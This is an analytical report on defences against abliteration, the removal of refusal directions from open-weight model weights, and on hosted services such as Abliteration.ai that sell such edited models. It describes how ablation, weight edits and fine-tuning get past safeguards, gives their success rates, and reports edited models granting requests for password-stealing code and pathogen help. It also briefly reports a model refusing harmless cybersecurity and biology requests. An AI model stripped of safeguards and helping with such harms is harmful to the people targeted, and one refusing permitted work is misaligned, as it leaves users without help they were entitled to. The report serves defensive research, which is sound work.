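Abliteration begins with an estimate of the refusal direction, and several defences try to make that estimate wrong. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal signal with a short random vector $\mathbf{a}$, called an alias. In the simplest version, a matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$\tilde{W} = W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W + \mathbf{a}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top W$$

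The first two terms are the abliteration edit, and the third puts the removed signal back in a different direction. In the toy model from earlier sections, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Suppose a component would have written (3, 0, 4), whose dot product with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 5. With $\mathbf{a}$ = (0.02, −0.01, 0.03), it writes $5\mathbf{a}$ = (0.1, −0.05, 0.15) instead. Truong then adjusts the later-layer matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to the alias roughly as they did to the original signal.

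Truong scored the models on refusal, with higher scores meaning more refusal. Llama 3 8B scored about 10 before abliteration. Afterwards it scored 5.69 without the defence and 7.85 with it, a gain of 2.16 points. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.70 points, from −16.01 to −1.31, but remained further below its original score, which was about 7. Truong acknowledges that abliteration still partly succeeds on Gemma. The defence also cut Gemma's score on school mathematics from 56% to 34%, while Llama's fell by only about a point. Truong tested one standard form of abliteration, and points out that the defence is useless once the unprotected weights are public.

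Another approach leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a louder false one. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, rewrite a few MLP neurons that normally contribute little. Each of these measures the refusal component of its input, $a$, and adds to the stream

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector at right angles to the refusal direction, and $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a negative $a$ produces almost nothing, while a large positive $a$ produces a very large decoy. If the decoy adds 12 to the middle entry of the toy model's harmful average and nothing to the harmless one, the difference in means changes from (3, 0, 4) to (3, 12, 4), which points about 67° away from the true direction. A decoy four times as strong would make it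 84°. An attacker who removes the estimated direction then removes mostly decoy.

Random decoys reduced the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B only from 85% to 72%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore optimised the decoys against a simulated attack, and the rate fell to 1.8%. The optimised decoys also reduced the success rate of an automated tool that edits the weights from 88.7% to 18%. Optimising one set of decoys takes about two minutes on one data-centre processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the defences that retrain the model.

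Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, a study from JPMorgan Chase, reduce the difference that the attacker is trying to measure. They project harmful and harmless activations onto the refusal direction and calculate

$$d = \frac{(m_h - m_b)^2}{v_h + v_b}$$

from the two means, $m_h$ and $m_b$, and the two variances, $v_h$ and $v_b$. In the toy model the means are 7.2 and 2.2. If both variances are 1, $d$ is 12.5. Training that brought the means to within 0.5 of each other would reduce it to 0.125. The training lowers $d$ while other terms in the loss hold the model to its original refusals and answers, so refusal has to come to depend on something other than the average difference. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, an abliterated Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.80 without this defence and 0.05 with it.

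In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that attackers will remove refusals and trains the model to give false answers to hazardous requests once they do. The training simulates the removal, and the released version still refuses as before. Seven of the eight models met the criteria set in advance. A beginner might not notice that the instructions were wrong, though an expert might. The false answers could also mislead a security professional who had edited the model for legitimate work.

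### Circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, target harmful content instead of refusal. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards right angles to the original model's, while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to the original's. A harmful answer should therefore break down as the model writes it. Xie and colleagues complain that the output is often gibberish, and that a clear refusal would serve users better.

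Circuit breakers don't rely on refusal, yet they protect only some models after refusal is removed. Xie and colleagues found that ablation succeeded 1.2% of the time on a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, 39.5% on a Gemma model and 66% on Llama 2. The rate on Llama 3 rose to 48% when they ablated the direction calculated from the undefended model. Truong found no benefit, but used a score that measures refusal, which may miss a defence that turns harmful answers into nonsense.

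The evidence on side effects is also unclear. Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3's score on school mathematics from 75 to 43. But the same table lists identical scores, to two decimal places, for a Mistral model with circuit breakers, so one pair is probably a copying error. Muhamed and colleagues measured a loss of only half a point on general knowledge.

Tamper-resistant training is a defence against fine-tuning. As Kuo and colleagues describe it, each round of training simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, checks how far the resulting model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would end in refusals:

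$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $A(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ for an average over many such attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. A related method, SEAM, arranges the weights so that any fine-tuning step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary ones worse.

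Kuo and colleagues tested five defences against fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time on the undefended model and between 50% and 76% on the defended ones, with tamper-resistant training doing best. A weight edit that involved no training succeeded 99% of the time on the undefended model and 79–98% of the time on the defended ones. The defences were designed for attackers who have to teach the model something harmful, but the model has usually learned it already.

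The range of 79–98% comes from the generous count over many edited copies. The result for tamper-resistant training is especially uncertain. It was 83% in this experiment but only 26% on the same benchmark in another experiment with a different judge. On HarmBench, one table gives 33% and another 77% for what should be the same test. The result for SEAM is more consistent, at 73% or higher in every test of the 8-billion-parameter model. Tamper-resistant training also lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 68 to 47.

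### Results against other attacks

A defence that works very well against one kind of removal can be almost useless against another. Muhamed and colleagues ran the same tests on several defences for Llama 3 8B. The last column of the table gives the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model answered before any attack, and the other columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. RepBend is another method that reshapes a model's activations during training.

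| Defence | Ablation at run time | Automated weight edit | Repeated, adaptive ablation | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – | 94.8 |
| Training under ablation (Yu and colleagues) | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Decoy directions | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

Training under ablation cut attack success from 53% to 10% in its first test, but it gave almost no protection against the weight edit, a different form of removal from the one used in training. In the adaptive test, the attacker estimates the direction again after each removal, up to eight times, and the column gives the worst result for the defender. No defence in the table kept that figure below 58%. The decoy method needed a version with more varied decoys for this test, because the version that works best against a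 single estimate is weaker against several.

Brugere and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They noticed that a broken model can look safe, because a classifier finds nothing harmful in gibberish, evasions or blanket refusals. So they combined harm with three measures of answer quality and a test of general knowledge:

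$$\text{score} = (1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{K}{K_0}\right)$$

Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and $K$ and $K_0$ are the general-knowledge scores with and without the defence. One defended Llama model had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless prompts, so it could score at most 0.14. Truong's aliases produced similarly low harm on a small Gemma model, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question.

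Brugere and colleagues found that every defence except their own scored worse than no defence on at least one model. Training under ablation scored worse on five of the eight models. They ran each defence at its published settings, so the results depend partly on tuning. When they searched for better settings on one Qwen model, the score for circuit breakers rose from 0.46 to 0.76.

Both comparisons come from researchers promoting their own defence. INSEP's training simulates one of the five attacks, which no rival's training did, and the attackers' prompts largely overlapped with its training prompts. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model. Neither comparison includes fine-tuning, which an attacker could also use. Kuo and colleagues found that training against the weight edit left the success rate of fine-tuning unchanged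 at 77%. Adding tamper-resistant training lowered that rate to 43%, but the weight edit still succeeded 67% of the time.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

All these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model, apart from whatever they damage by accident. A developer can instead remove documents containing that knowledge from the training data before training. An attacker could still make such a model comply, but its answers would contain less dangerous information. Kuo and colleagues conclude from their results that robust protection will require removing harmful knowledge, not just defending refusals.

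The most direct evidence is from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences.

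The researchers found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was included in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover some of what the filter had removed, as long as the information was public. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models already in circulation, and an attacker with enough suitable text and computing power can still teach a filtered model the subject.

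Changing the training data may also make refusal harder to remove. Young cites a study of a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version with safety built into every stage of early training resisted abliteration best. This benefit is separate from that of leaving knowledge out of the model, and the evidence for it is limited so far.

Filtering training data suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge found in a fairly small and recognisable set of documents, most clearly biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. Filtering is much less useful against harassment, fraud, disinformation or sexual content involving children, because a model needs little beyond ordinary fluency to write them. For example, a model that can write business letters can also write fraudulent ones.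 Removing examples of such content from the training data might still make the output less convincing.

Hacking falls somewhere in between. A developer could remove working exploits and attack manuals from the training data, but much of the skill comes from understanding programs and finding their faults, which also makes a model useful to programmers. GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits probably comes in large part from its general coding ability. A filter strict enough to prevent exploit-building would probably make the model worse at coding too.

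### What a test before release would need

Proposals to require testing before release would achieve little if a model could pass by resisting only older editing methods. A useful test would use the exact weights that the developer plans to publish, and the testers would know which defence the developer had used. It would cover ablation at run time, edits that remove one or several directions, current automated tools, harmful fine-tuning, and combinations of these. An attacker needs only one method to work, so the main reported figure should be the worst result rather than the average.

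The testers would have to state how much computing power and time they used. They would also have to repeat their attempts, because Young's repeated searches often gave quite different results. Young also cites work by Qi and colleagues in which small changes to an attack reversed the conclusion about whether a defence worked. Testing an undefended version of the same model as a control would show how much protection the defence added.

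Besides counting refusals, the testers would need to check whether the edited model's answers are coherent and correct, have people verify a sample of the automatic judgements, and measure how the defence affects responses to harmless requests and ordinary ability. They would also need to compare the edited model's abilities in the most dangerous fields with those of models already available. A model that can't give useful help with pathogens may be safer to publish, even if editing removes all its refusals, than a model that can give a great deal of help and keeps half of them. Any result would soon be out of date, because editing tools improve and the published weights don't change.

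No developer of a large open-weight model appears to have published a test that covers all this. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI trained it with access to a web browser for biology and on security competitions for hacking. The fine-tuned model still did less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. This was a serious test of what an attacker might gain, run with more expertise than most attackers have. But it assumed that refusals would be removed, didn't measure how hard that was, and covered only two kinds of harm.

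For GLM-5.3, the most detailed public measurements are Anthropic's, which came only after the weights were public.

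## How a hosted service for edited models is built

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.3* that the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Three days after the weights appeared, Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, was selling access to an edited version.

According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Abliteration.ai started in 2025 and edited the model by "orthogonalization", another name for removing a refusal direction from the weights. On its website, the company promised that the edit would leave the model's abilities unchanged. That is probably a slight exaggeration, because GLM-5.3 scored a few per cent lower on some hacking tests after Anthropic's researchers edited it. Fame Systems' *Startup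 Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) adds that outsiders can't confirm the company's claim that it made the edit itself.

Customers can use the model through a web page or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch report. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security teams, online moderation departments, AI researchers and defence contractors. Fame Systems reports strong early demand for testing whether outsiders can talk AI agents like those used by banks into unauthorised actions. The company also sells a tool for generating training data in bulk, which it describes in *The unrestricted LLM platform for high-risk industries*.

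In October 2026 the company added a cheaper model. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, describes it as based on the GLM model, but also quotes the company's announcement, which identifies it as an edit of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another Chinese developer. The company offered it to defenders who need "the most cyber-capable models". Yet Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% on Anthropic's internal test of taking control of a program, compared with 4% for GLM-5.3. The company seems to have used a later release, which may do better. A host can replace the model and keep the same accounts, filters and rules.

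### From account to answer

Suppose a security consultant, with a client's permission, uses a service of this kind to reproduce a flaw in the client's software. The consultant opens an account and receives a key, a secret string that accompanies every request. The host now has the consultant's contact details and, for a paying customer, a billing record. According to *Trust Center*, its summary of its security practices, Abliteration.ai uses Stripe to process payments and typically keeps billing records for seven years.

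SC Media reports that the company had no robust identity verification as of September. Payment details are therefore the main link between an account and a real person, and some users of the free tier may not provide them. The host can limit how fast an account sends requests, look for unusual patterns of use, and revoke the account's key. But without an identity check, someone who loses an account can return with a new email address and another card.

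Encryption protects the consultant's request on its way to the host. The host must decrypt the request for the model to process it, so the host's software can read the text even if the host never stores it. A serving filter can then check the request and block it before the model runs.

It isn't entirely clear how much Abliteration.ai filters by default. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. A filter may block such text, or some refusals may remain in the weights. Other limits seem loose. Wright reports that when TechCrunch tested the service, it granted requests for code to steal passwords from Chrome and for help growing a dangerous pathogen.

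The edited model then writes an answer, which the host can influence by adding standing instructions. These greatly reduced harmful compliance in the edited Llama 2 model that Arditi and colleagues tested. The host can also read the model's activations. In some edited models, these still differ between harmful and harmless requests, so a host could in principle use them to trigger an alarm.

A second filter can check the answer, but this is harder when a service streams it, sending each piece as the model writes it, as Abliteration.ai and many other services do. The filter must either check unfinished text or hold the answer back until it is complete. If it detects a problem halfway through a streamed answer, the user has already received the first half.

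Afterwards the company keeps the token count, the time, any error code and the billing details. According to its data policy, *Zero Retention*, it does not store the request, the answer or any images by default. From these records, the company could tell that the consultant used 40,000 tokens on Tuesday night, but not whether the consultant was testing the client's software or attacking somebody else's.

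### Rules that customers write

Customers who want more control can pay extra for the Policy Gateway, software that sits between their application and the model. *Policy gateway backend guide (bring your own policy)* describes the buyers as teams building assistants, internal tools or agents, so the customer's own users or staff often type the requests.

The company's marketing lists five things the gateway can do with a request: allow it, refuse it, rewrite it, redact it (remove sensitive details), or escalate it to a person. The technical documentation, *Policy Gateway*, describes redaction as a separate setting and instead lists replacing the model's answer with a short summary as the fifth outcome.

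A customer can write an allowlist of terms, at least one of which every request must contain, and a denylist of terms that trigger one of the other outcomes. The customer can also choose categories such as harassment or hate, which follow OpenAI's content moderation scheme. If a shop's allowlist contains only the word "refund", the gateway will refuse "Where is my money?". A message that mentions a refund and then asks for something unrelated will pass the allowlist, and only a denylist term or a category can catch it. Keyword matching has the same weakness when it is used to count refusals.

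Rules of this kind also can't verify facts about the user. In a demonstration on the company's home page, the gateway allows a request for reconnaissance techniques "for an authorized engagement" under a policy for authorised security work. A rule can detect those words, but not whether the system's owner gave permission.

According to the documentation, the gateway evaluates every request and every answer. But in the steps the company lists in *Policy Gateway Integration*, the term lists apply to the user's request, and the only check explicitly applied to the answer is the removal of sensitive details. If those are all the steps, a harmless-looking request that produces a harmful answer could get through.

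A customer can also run a policy in shadow mode, which records what the rules would have done but blocks nothing, or enforce it on a random share of requests. If that share is 50%, a forbidden request sent three times would get through at least once seven times in eight. A policy can also suspend itself if refusals, or other outcomes that the customer chooses, become too frequent. This protects a business from a badly written rule that blocks everyone, but a burst of real misuse could also trigger the suspension.

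With the gateway, the customer decides what is unacceptable and who reviews difficult cases, which the developer of a closed model would normally decide. The customer can also hold much of the evidence, because the gateway can send a record of each decision to the customer's logging system and the customer can label each request with a user's account number. If someone misuses a shop's assistant, the shop can identify them, while the host may have only a label such as "user-12345".

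This makes sense for a bank that gives its staff an assistant, because the bank knows its staff and its legal duties better than the host does. But the gateway only protects customers from their own users, so it doesn't stop a customer from harming other people. A customer who plans to commit crimes has no reason to pay extra for rules that prevent them. When the company advertises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't", "you" means the account holder.

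### The cost of keeping no records

Zero retention benefits the security consultant, whose requests may describe flaws that the client has not yet fixed. A thief can't later steal text that the host never stored. Zero retention is a stronger promise than not training on customers' data, because a company can keep text for other purposes without training on it. Abliteration.ai explains the difference in *zero data retention vs no training vs ephemeral processing*.

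The disadvantage is that the host can judge the content of a request only while it is processing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) warns that some serious misuse becomes visible only across several interactions, for example when someone keeps probing the safeguards or coordinates several accounts. Suppose a filter catches a forbidden request 95% of the time, and someone words the request in 50 different ways. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the probability that at least one got through would be

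$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. A host that kept a record of earlier attempts could suspend the account after the first few.

A host doesn't need to store text for that, because a count of blocked requests for each account would be enough. Abliteration.ai keeps error codes, which could provide such a count if blocked requests produce them, and the gateway also stores its decisions. But a count doesn't show whether the filter was right, so if a customer appeals against a suspension, the host has no text to review. Fame Systems points out that information the police need to investigate a crime may also be missing.

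Other companies keep some records. ISMS Copilot, an assistant for information-security work, has a privacy setting that stops it from storing ordinary messages, but it still keeps flagged ones for a year. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hosts models from several developers on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it will keep all traffic to certain models for up to 30 days for automated checks after a temporary exemption for some customers ends on 31 December 2026.

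In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. The text stays on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any suspected misuse, and the customer can choose to share the text in an appeal. The one exception is images flagged as possible CSAM, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even when a customer has zero retention, because the law requires it to report such material.

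### Hosting compared with downloading

Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a model on its own service. A company that hosts an edited model has the same powers over its own copy. Abliteration.ai doesn't offer its edited weights for download, so a customer whose key it revokes loses access to them. If the company discovers a new kind of misuse, it can add a filter for all its customers at once.

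Hosting also lets people use the model from an ordinary laptop with an internet connection, without the hardware needed to run it. According to Hardwareluxx's *GLM-5.2*, once the weights of GLM-5.3's predecessor were public, hardware alone determined who could use them. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, perhaps for a more compressed copy than the one Tom's Hardware described, and even that is far beyond an ordinary laptop.

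Using a hosted service is probably also much cheaper than renting processors. Abliteration.ai listed an earlier model at roughly $5 per million tokens, so 100 million tokens would cost about $500, compared with Tom's Hardware's estimate of more than $8,000 on rented processors. Abliteration.ai's GLM-based model may cost more, but a host can share its machines among many customers, while a person who rents them alone pays for all the idle time.

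The effect of hosting on misuse depends on the user. A well-funded group can run the model on its own machines and would give up some secrecy by using a host. Someone with little money gains access to a model they could not otherwise run, although the host can cut them off. A host that stores no text and checks no identities provides this access while making little use of its ability to monitor these users.

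### Resellers and routers

A user's request may reach the host through a reseller, which buys access to models and sells it on, or through a router, which gives customers a single account and passes their requests to many hosts. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3-Flash under the name Ox Alpha on a router called OpenRouter, so users did not know whose model they were using.

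Suppose someone uses an app whose developer reaches an edited model through a router. In the simplest case, control is spread over five companies:

| Company | What it can normally see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | The user's account and the conversation | One user |
| Router | The app developer's account and the text | One app |
| Host | The router's account and the text | The router and all its customers |
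| Cloud provider | The host's account and its use of the machines | The host's whole service |
| Developer of the original model | Nothing | Nothing, once the weights are public |

Abliteration.ai rents machines from large cloud providers, so it too depends on another company's terms.

Companies that pass requests from customers to hosts can add their own limits. ElectronHub, a reseller, scans requests before passing them on and blocks those that involve child sexual abuse, weapons or other serious harm, although it doesn't store conversations. XAI Router's *Terms of Service and Content Review* goes further and prohibits pornographic, violent and political content, and the company may freeze the accounts of users who often trigger its review. If a router like this offered an edited model, the model might answer political questions, but the router's terms would still prohibit them. A customer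 who went directly to the host would avoid that restriction.

Developers can use contracts to apply their content limits to people who use their models through another company's service. The Anthropic terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* require AWS's customers and their users to follow Anthropic's usage policy. But when AWS retains text for abuse detection, it doesn't share it with the models' developers, so only AWS may be able to see when someone breaks a developer's rules.

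A longer chain also makes misuse harder to trace. The app developer may know who the user is but not store the text, while the host sees the text but can identify only the router. The host also has a reason not to revoke the router's key, because doing so would cut off many customers who did nothing wrong.

### Vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic also want to serve security professionals, but check them first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives software developers access to a model of the same class as Claude Mythos so they can repair flaws before such models become widely available. Zhipu also worked with vetted security partners, but only for two weeks of safety tests before it released GLM-5.3's weights.

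Under vetted access, the developer keeps the weights and chooses who may use the more permissive model. It knows whom to contact if something goes wrong, and it can relax its filters for people with a good reason to ask dangerous questions. But some legitimate users will not qualify. A consultant at an established firm may be approved more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small free software project. Those left with the ordinary model may find it too cautious. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. Abliteration.ai seems to be trying to attract such customers.

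According to Fame Systems, Abliteration.ai argues that identity checks are a poor way to separate legitimate users from abusive ones, and that barriers to access could exclude smaller providers. A passport doesn't show what someone intends to do, and an employee of a vetted company can still misuse the model. But identity checks also make bans harder to evade and give investigators a name, without requiring the host to predict anyone's behaviour. These benefits are especially valuable when the host has no text to examine.

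A host could also sell an edited model only to customers it has vetted. It could accept only registered organisations, ask for proof that a client has agreed to a security test, and keep the text of flagged requests. It would probably lose some customers to hosts that asked for less, and it couldn't stop people from running public copies of the model on their own machines.

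## Which content hosts still block

A host that has removed a model's trained refusals can still choose which requests to block. In September 2026, Abliteration.ai's spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company limits text describing CSAM and text describing self-harm, the two limits it has publicly named. SC Media reported that the company was also working on limits for violence. Abliteration.ai leaves most other decisions to its customers.

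General hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to many open-weight models, normally with the trained refusals intact. Hugging Face distributes the models themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve their own closed models. These companies' written rules overlap a good deal on serious crime, but much less on lawful material that some of them would prefer not to produce.

### What the written rules cover

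Abliteration.ai's *Uncensored LLM API with developer-owned controls* (2026) describes customers' controls as meant for "lawful usage", so the company at least expects customers to obey the law. Its page for publishers, *AI for creative and publishing teams without overcautious filters*, lists violence and intimacy among the subjects the model can handle and lets each organisation set the boundaries. In a demonstration on the company's home page, the service refuses to help someone harass a colleague, but only because the imaginary customer has a rule against harassment.

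The general hosts rely on short clauses. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded both hosts' clauses in spring 2026, from terms last updated on 5 May. According to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy and Content Restrictions*, Together AI names weapons of mass destruction and sexual content involving minors, and covers nearly everything else by prohibiting content that is illegal, harmful, abusive or "otherwise objectionable".

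Fireworks AI's clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*, bans fraud, deception, the promotion of hatred or violence, and anything the company considers "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)". The clause doesn't mention children, although its ban on breaking the law would cover CSAM. Fireworks AI changed its terms again in July, but the change ConductAtlas describes concerned how the company settles disputes.

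Closed-model developers publish longer lists. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024.

In the table, "banned" means the rules name the category or something very close to it, and "broad ban" means only a general phrase covers it. "Filter" means the policy also describes software that blocks requests in that category. Other companies may run filters that their policies don't describe. "Customer" means the host leaves the limit to the customer. The entries for Abliteration.ai come from its public statements and product pages, which are not contract terms.

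| Category | Abliteration.ai (2026) | Together AI (May 2026) | Fireworks AI (May 2026) | OpenAI (Nov 2026) | Google (Dec 2024) | Anthropic (Nov 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM and sexual content about minors | Blocked, according to the company | Banned | Broad ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Self-harm | Blocked, according to the company | Broad ban | Broad ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |
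| Intimate images without consent | Makes no images | Broad ban | Broad ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Terrorism and violence | Customer; limits in preparation | Broad ban | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Customer | Banned | Broad ban | Banned | Broad ban | Banned; filter |
| Malware | Customer | Broad ban | Broad ban | Banned | Banned | Banned; filter |
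| Fraud | Customer | Broad ban | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Adult sexual content | Customer | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No general ban | Banned | Banned |

If a host's policy doesn't name a type of content, a broader ban usually still covers it. Google's policy has no entry for weapons, but it prohibits help with illegal activities, such as instructions for making regulated substances, which would cover a nerve agent. But customers can't tell where a broad ban stops. A novelist can't tell from Fireworks AI's clause whether the company would find a torture scene objectionable.

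The closed-model developers disagree most clearly about adult sexual content. Anthropic bans depictions of sex acts and erotic chats. Google bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification. OpenAI prohibits sexual violence, intimate content without consent and the exposure of minors to sexual material, but has no general ban on sexual content for adults.

The lists of prohibited content also change. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers. At that time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explicitly prohibited content related to eating disorders, but both now ban promoting them. The paper also listed both companies as prohibiting political campaigning. OpenAI still does, while Anthropic's current policy concentrates on deception, impersonation and election interference.

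Closed-model developers sometimes grant exceptions to their own rules. OpenAI can approve an otherwise prohibited use for a particular partner. Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

### What a model repository can block

Hugging Face isn't in the table because it doesn't see what people ask the models they download, so it can't block a fraudulent letter while allowing crime fiction. It can set rules for uploaded files and descriptions, take a model down, or restrict who may download it.

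The site lists thousands of abliterated models, so it evidently doesn't take a model down just because its refusals have been removed. WXXI News cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models outnumbered models on the site with safeguards removed by other methods.

A repository could more easily act against a model built for one prohibited purpose, such as making sexual images of a particular person, because the model's name, description or training examples may reveal that purpose. An ordinary abliterated model has no such signs, and people can use it for nearly every category in the table as well as for much harmless work. A repository therefore has to accept or reject all these uses together.

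### Written bans and enforced ones

A ban in a company's terms entitles the company to act against a customer who breaks it. To prevent the banned use, the company also needs a model that refuses, a filter that blocks the request, or a way of noticing the breach afterwards. Klyman distinguishes an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for users, from a model behaviour policy, which sets out what the model will and won't do. Refusal training and filters put a model behaviour policy into practice.

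Together AI's written bans are partly enforced by the refusal training each developer gives its model. If a general host let a customer upload a model edited to remove its refusal behaviour, the host's ban would still apply, but it would lose that enforcement. Hosts that specialise in edited models have deliberately given up this enforcement.

Companies have said little about how they enforce their policies. Klyman reports that, in a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, all ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Current policies give somewhat more detail. OpenAI describes monitoring and an appeals process, and it reports apparent CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic lists warnings, limits on use, suspension and termination. Neither policy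 gives an error rate for any category, so a reader can't tell how often a prohibited request gets through.

Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs, ran a pilot test of whether AI models would help terrorists. According to Hadley, almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help despite the models' safeguards. The testers were looking for failures, so the pilot can't establish a rate for ordinary use, but it does show that models can give terrorists a good deal of help even when terrorist use is banned.

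WXXI News reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and generate deepfake CSAM, despite the chatbots' safeguards. In September 2026, security researchers got two models from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, to give instructions for biological weapons and help plan assassinations. Wright reports that Moonshot opened an internal investigation. Wright also describes an Anthropic report on several attempts to use Claude for weapons development over the previous eight months. Because Anthropic detected these attempts, the report is evidence of enforcement as well as misuse, but it doesn't include any attempts that Anthropic missed.

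There is less public evidence about Abliteration.ai. The answers about password theft and a pathogen that TechCrunch obtained, according to Wright, fit the company's policy of leaving such limits to customers, so they aren't evidence that a filter failed. They do show that a user could get such answers without first passing a check on why they wanted them, but not how often the service would give them or whether they would have worked.

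Nobody seems to have published a test of the two limits the company does claim. A separate filter is the more likely explanation for them. Removing a single direction nearly eliminated safety refusals in Joad and colleagues' tests, so an ordinary abliteration would be unlikely to remove refusals about malware but leave those about CSAM and self-harm intact. The company could also have trained these refusals back into the model after the edit. The difference matters to customers because the company could adjust a filter in minutes but would have to retrain the model to change its refusals.

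Enforcement can also go further than the written ban. Anthropic says in its policy that its real-time safeguards may block an output, and that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". The policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, but a filter may block that research anyway because it can't verify the permission. Customers therefore have to read the terms and try the service to find out what it allows.

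### Errors in both directions

A filter usually gives each request a score, and the host chooses the score at which to block. A low threshold stops more forbidden requests and more harmless ones. Suppose the filter estimates that a request is forbidden with probability $p$. Let $c_m$ be the cost of missing a forbidden request and $c_w$ the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of $p\,c_m$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

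$$p > \frac{c_w}{c_w + c_m}$$

If blocking permitted content is as bad as letting forbidden content through, the host should block anything more likely than not to be forbidden. If letting forbidden content through is 99 times as bad, the host should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. A host might reasonably set a very low threshold for sexual content about minors and a high one for violence in fiction, but a customer who receives a refusal sees neither threshold.

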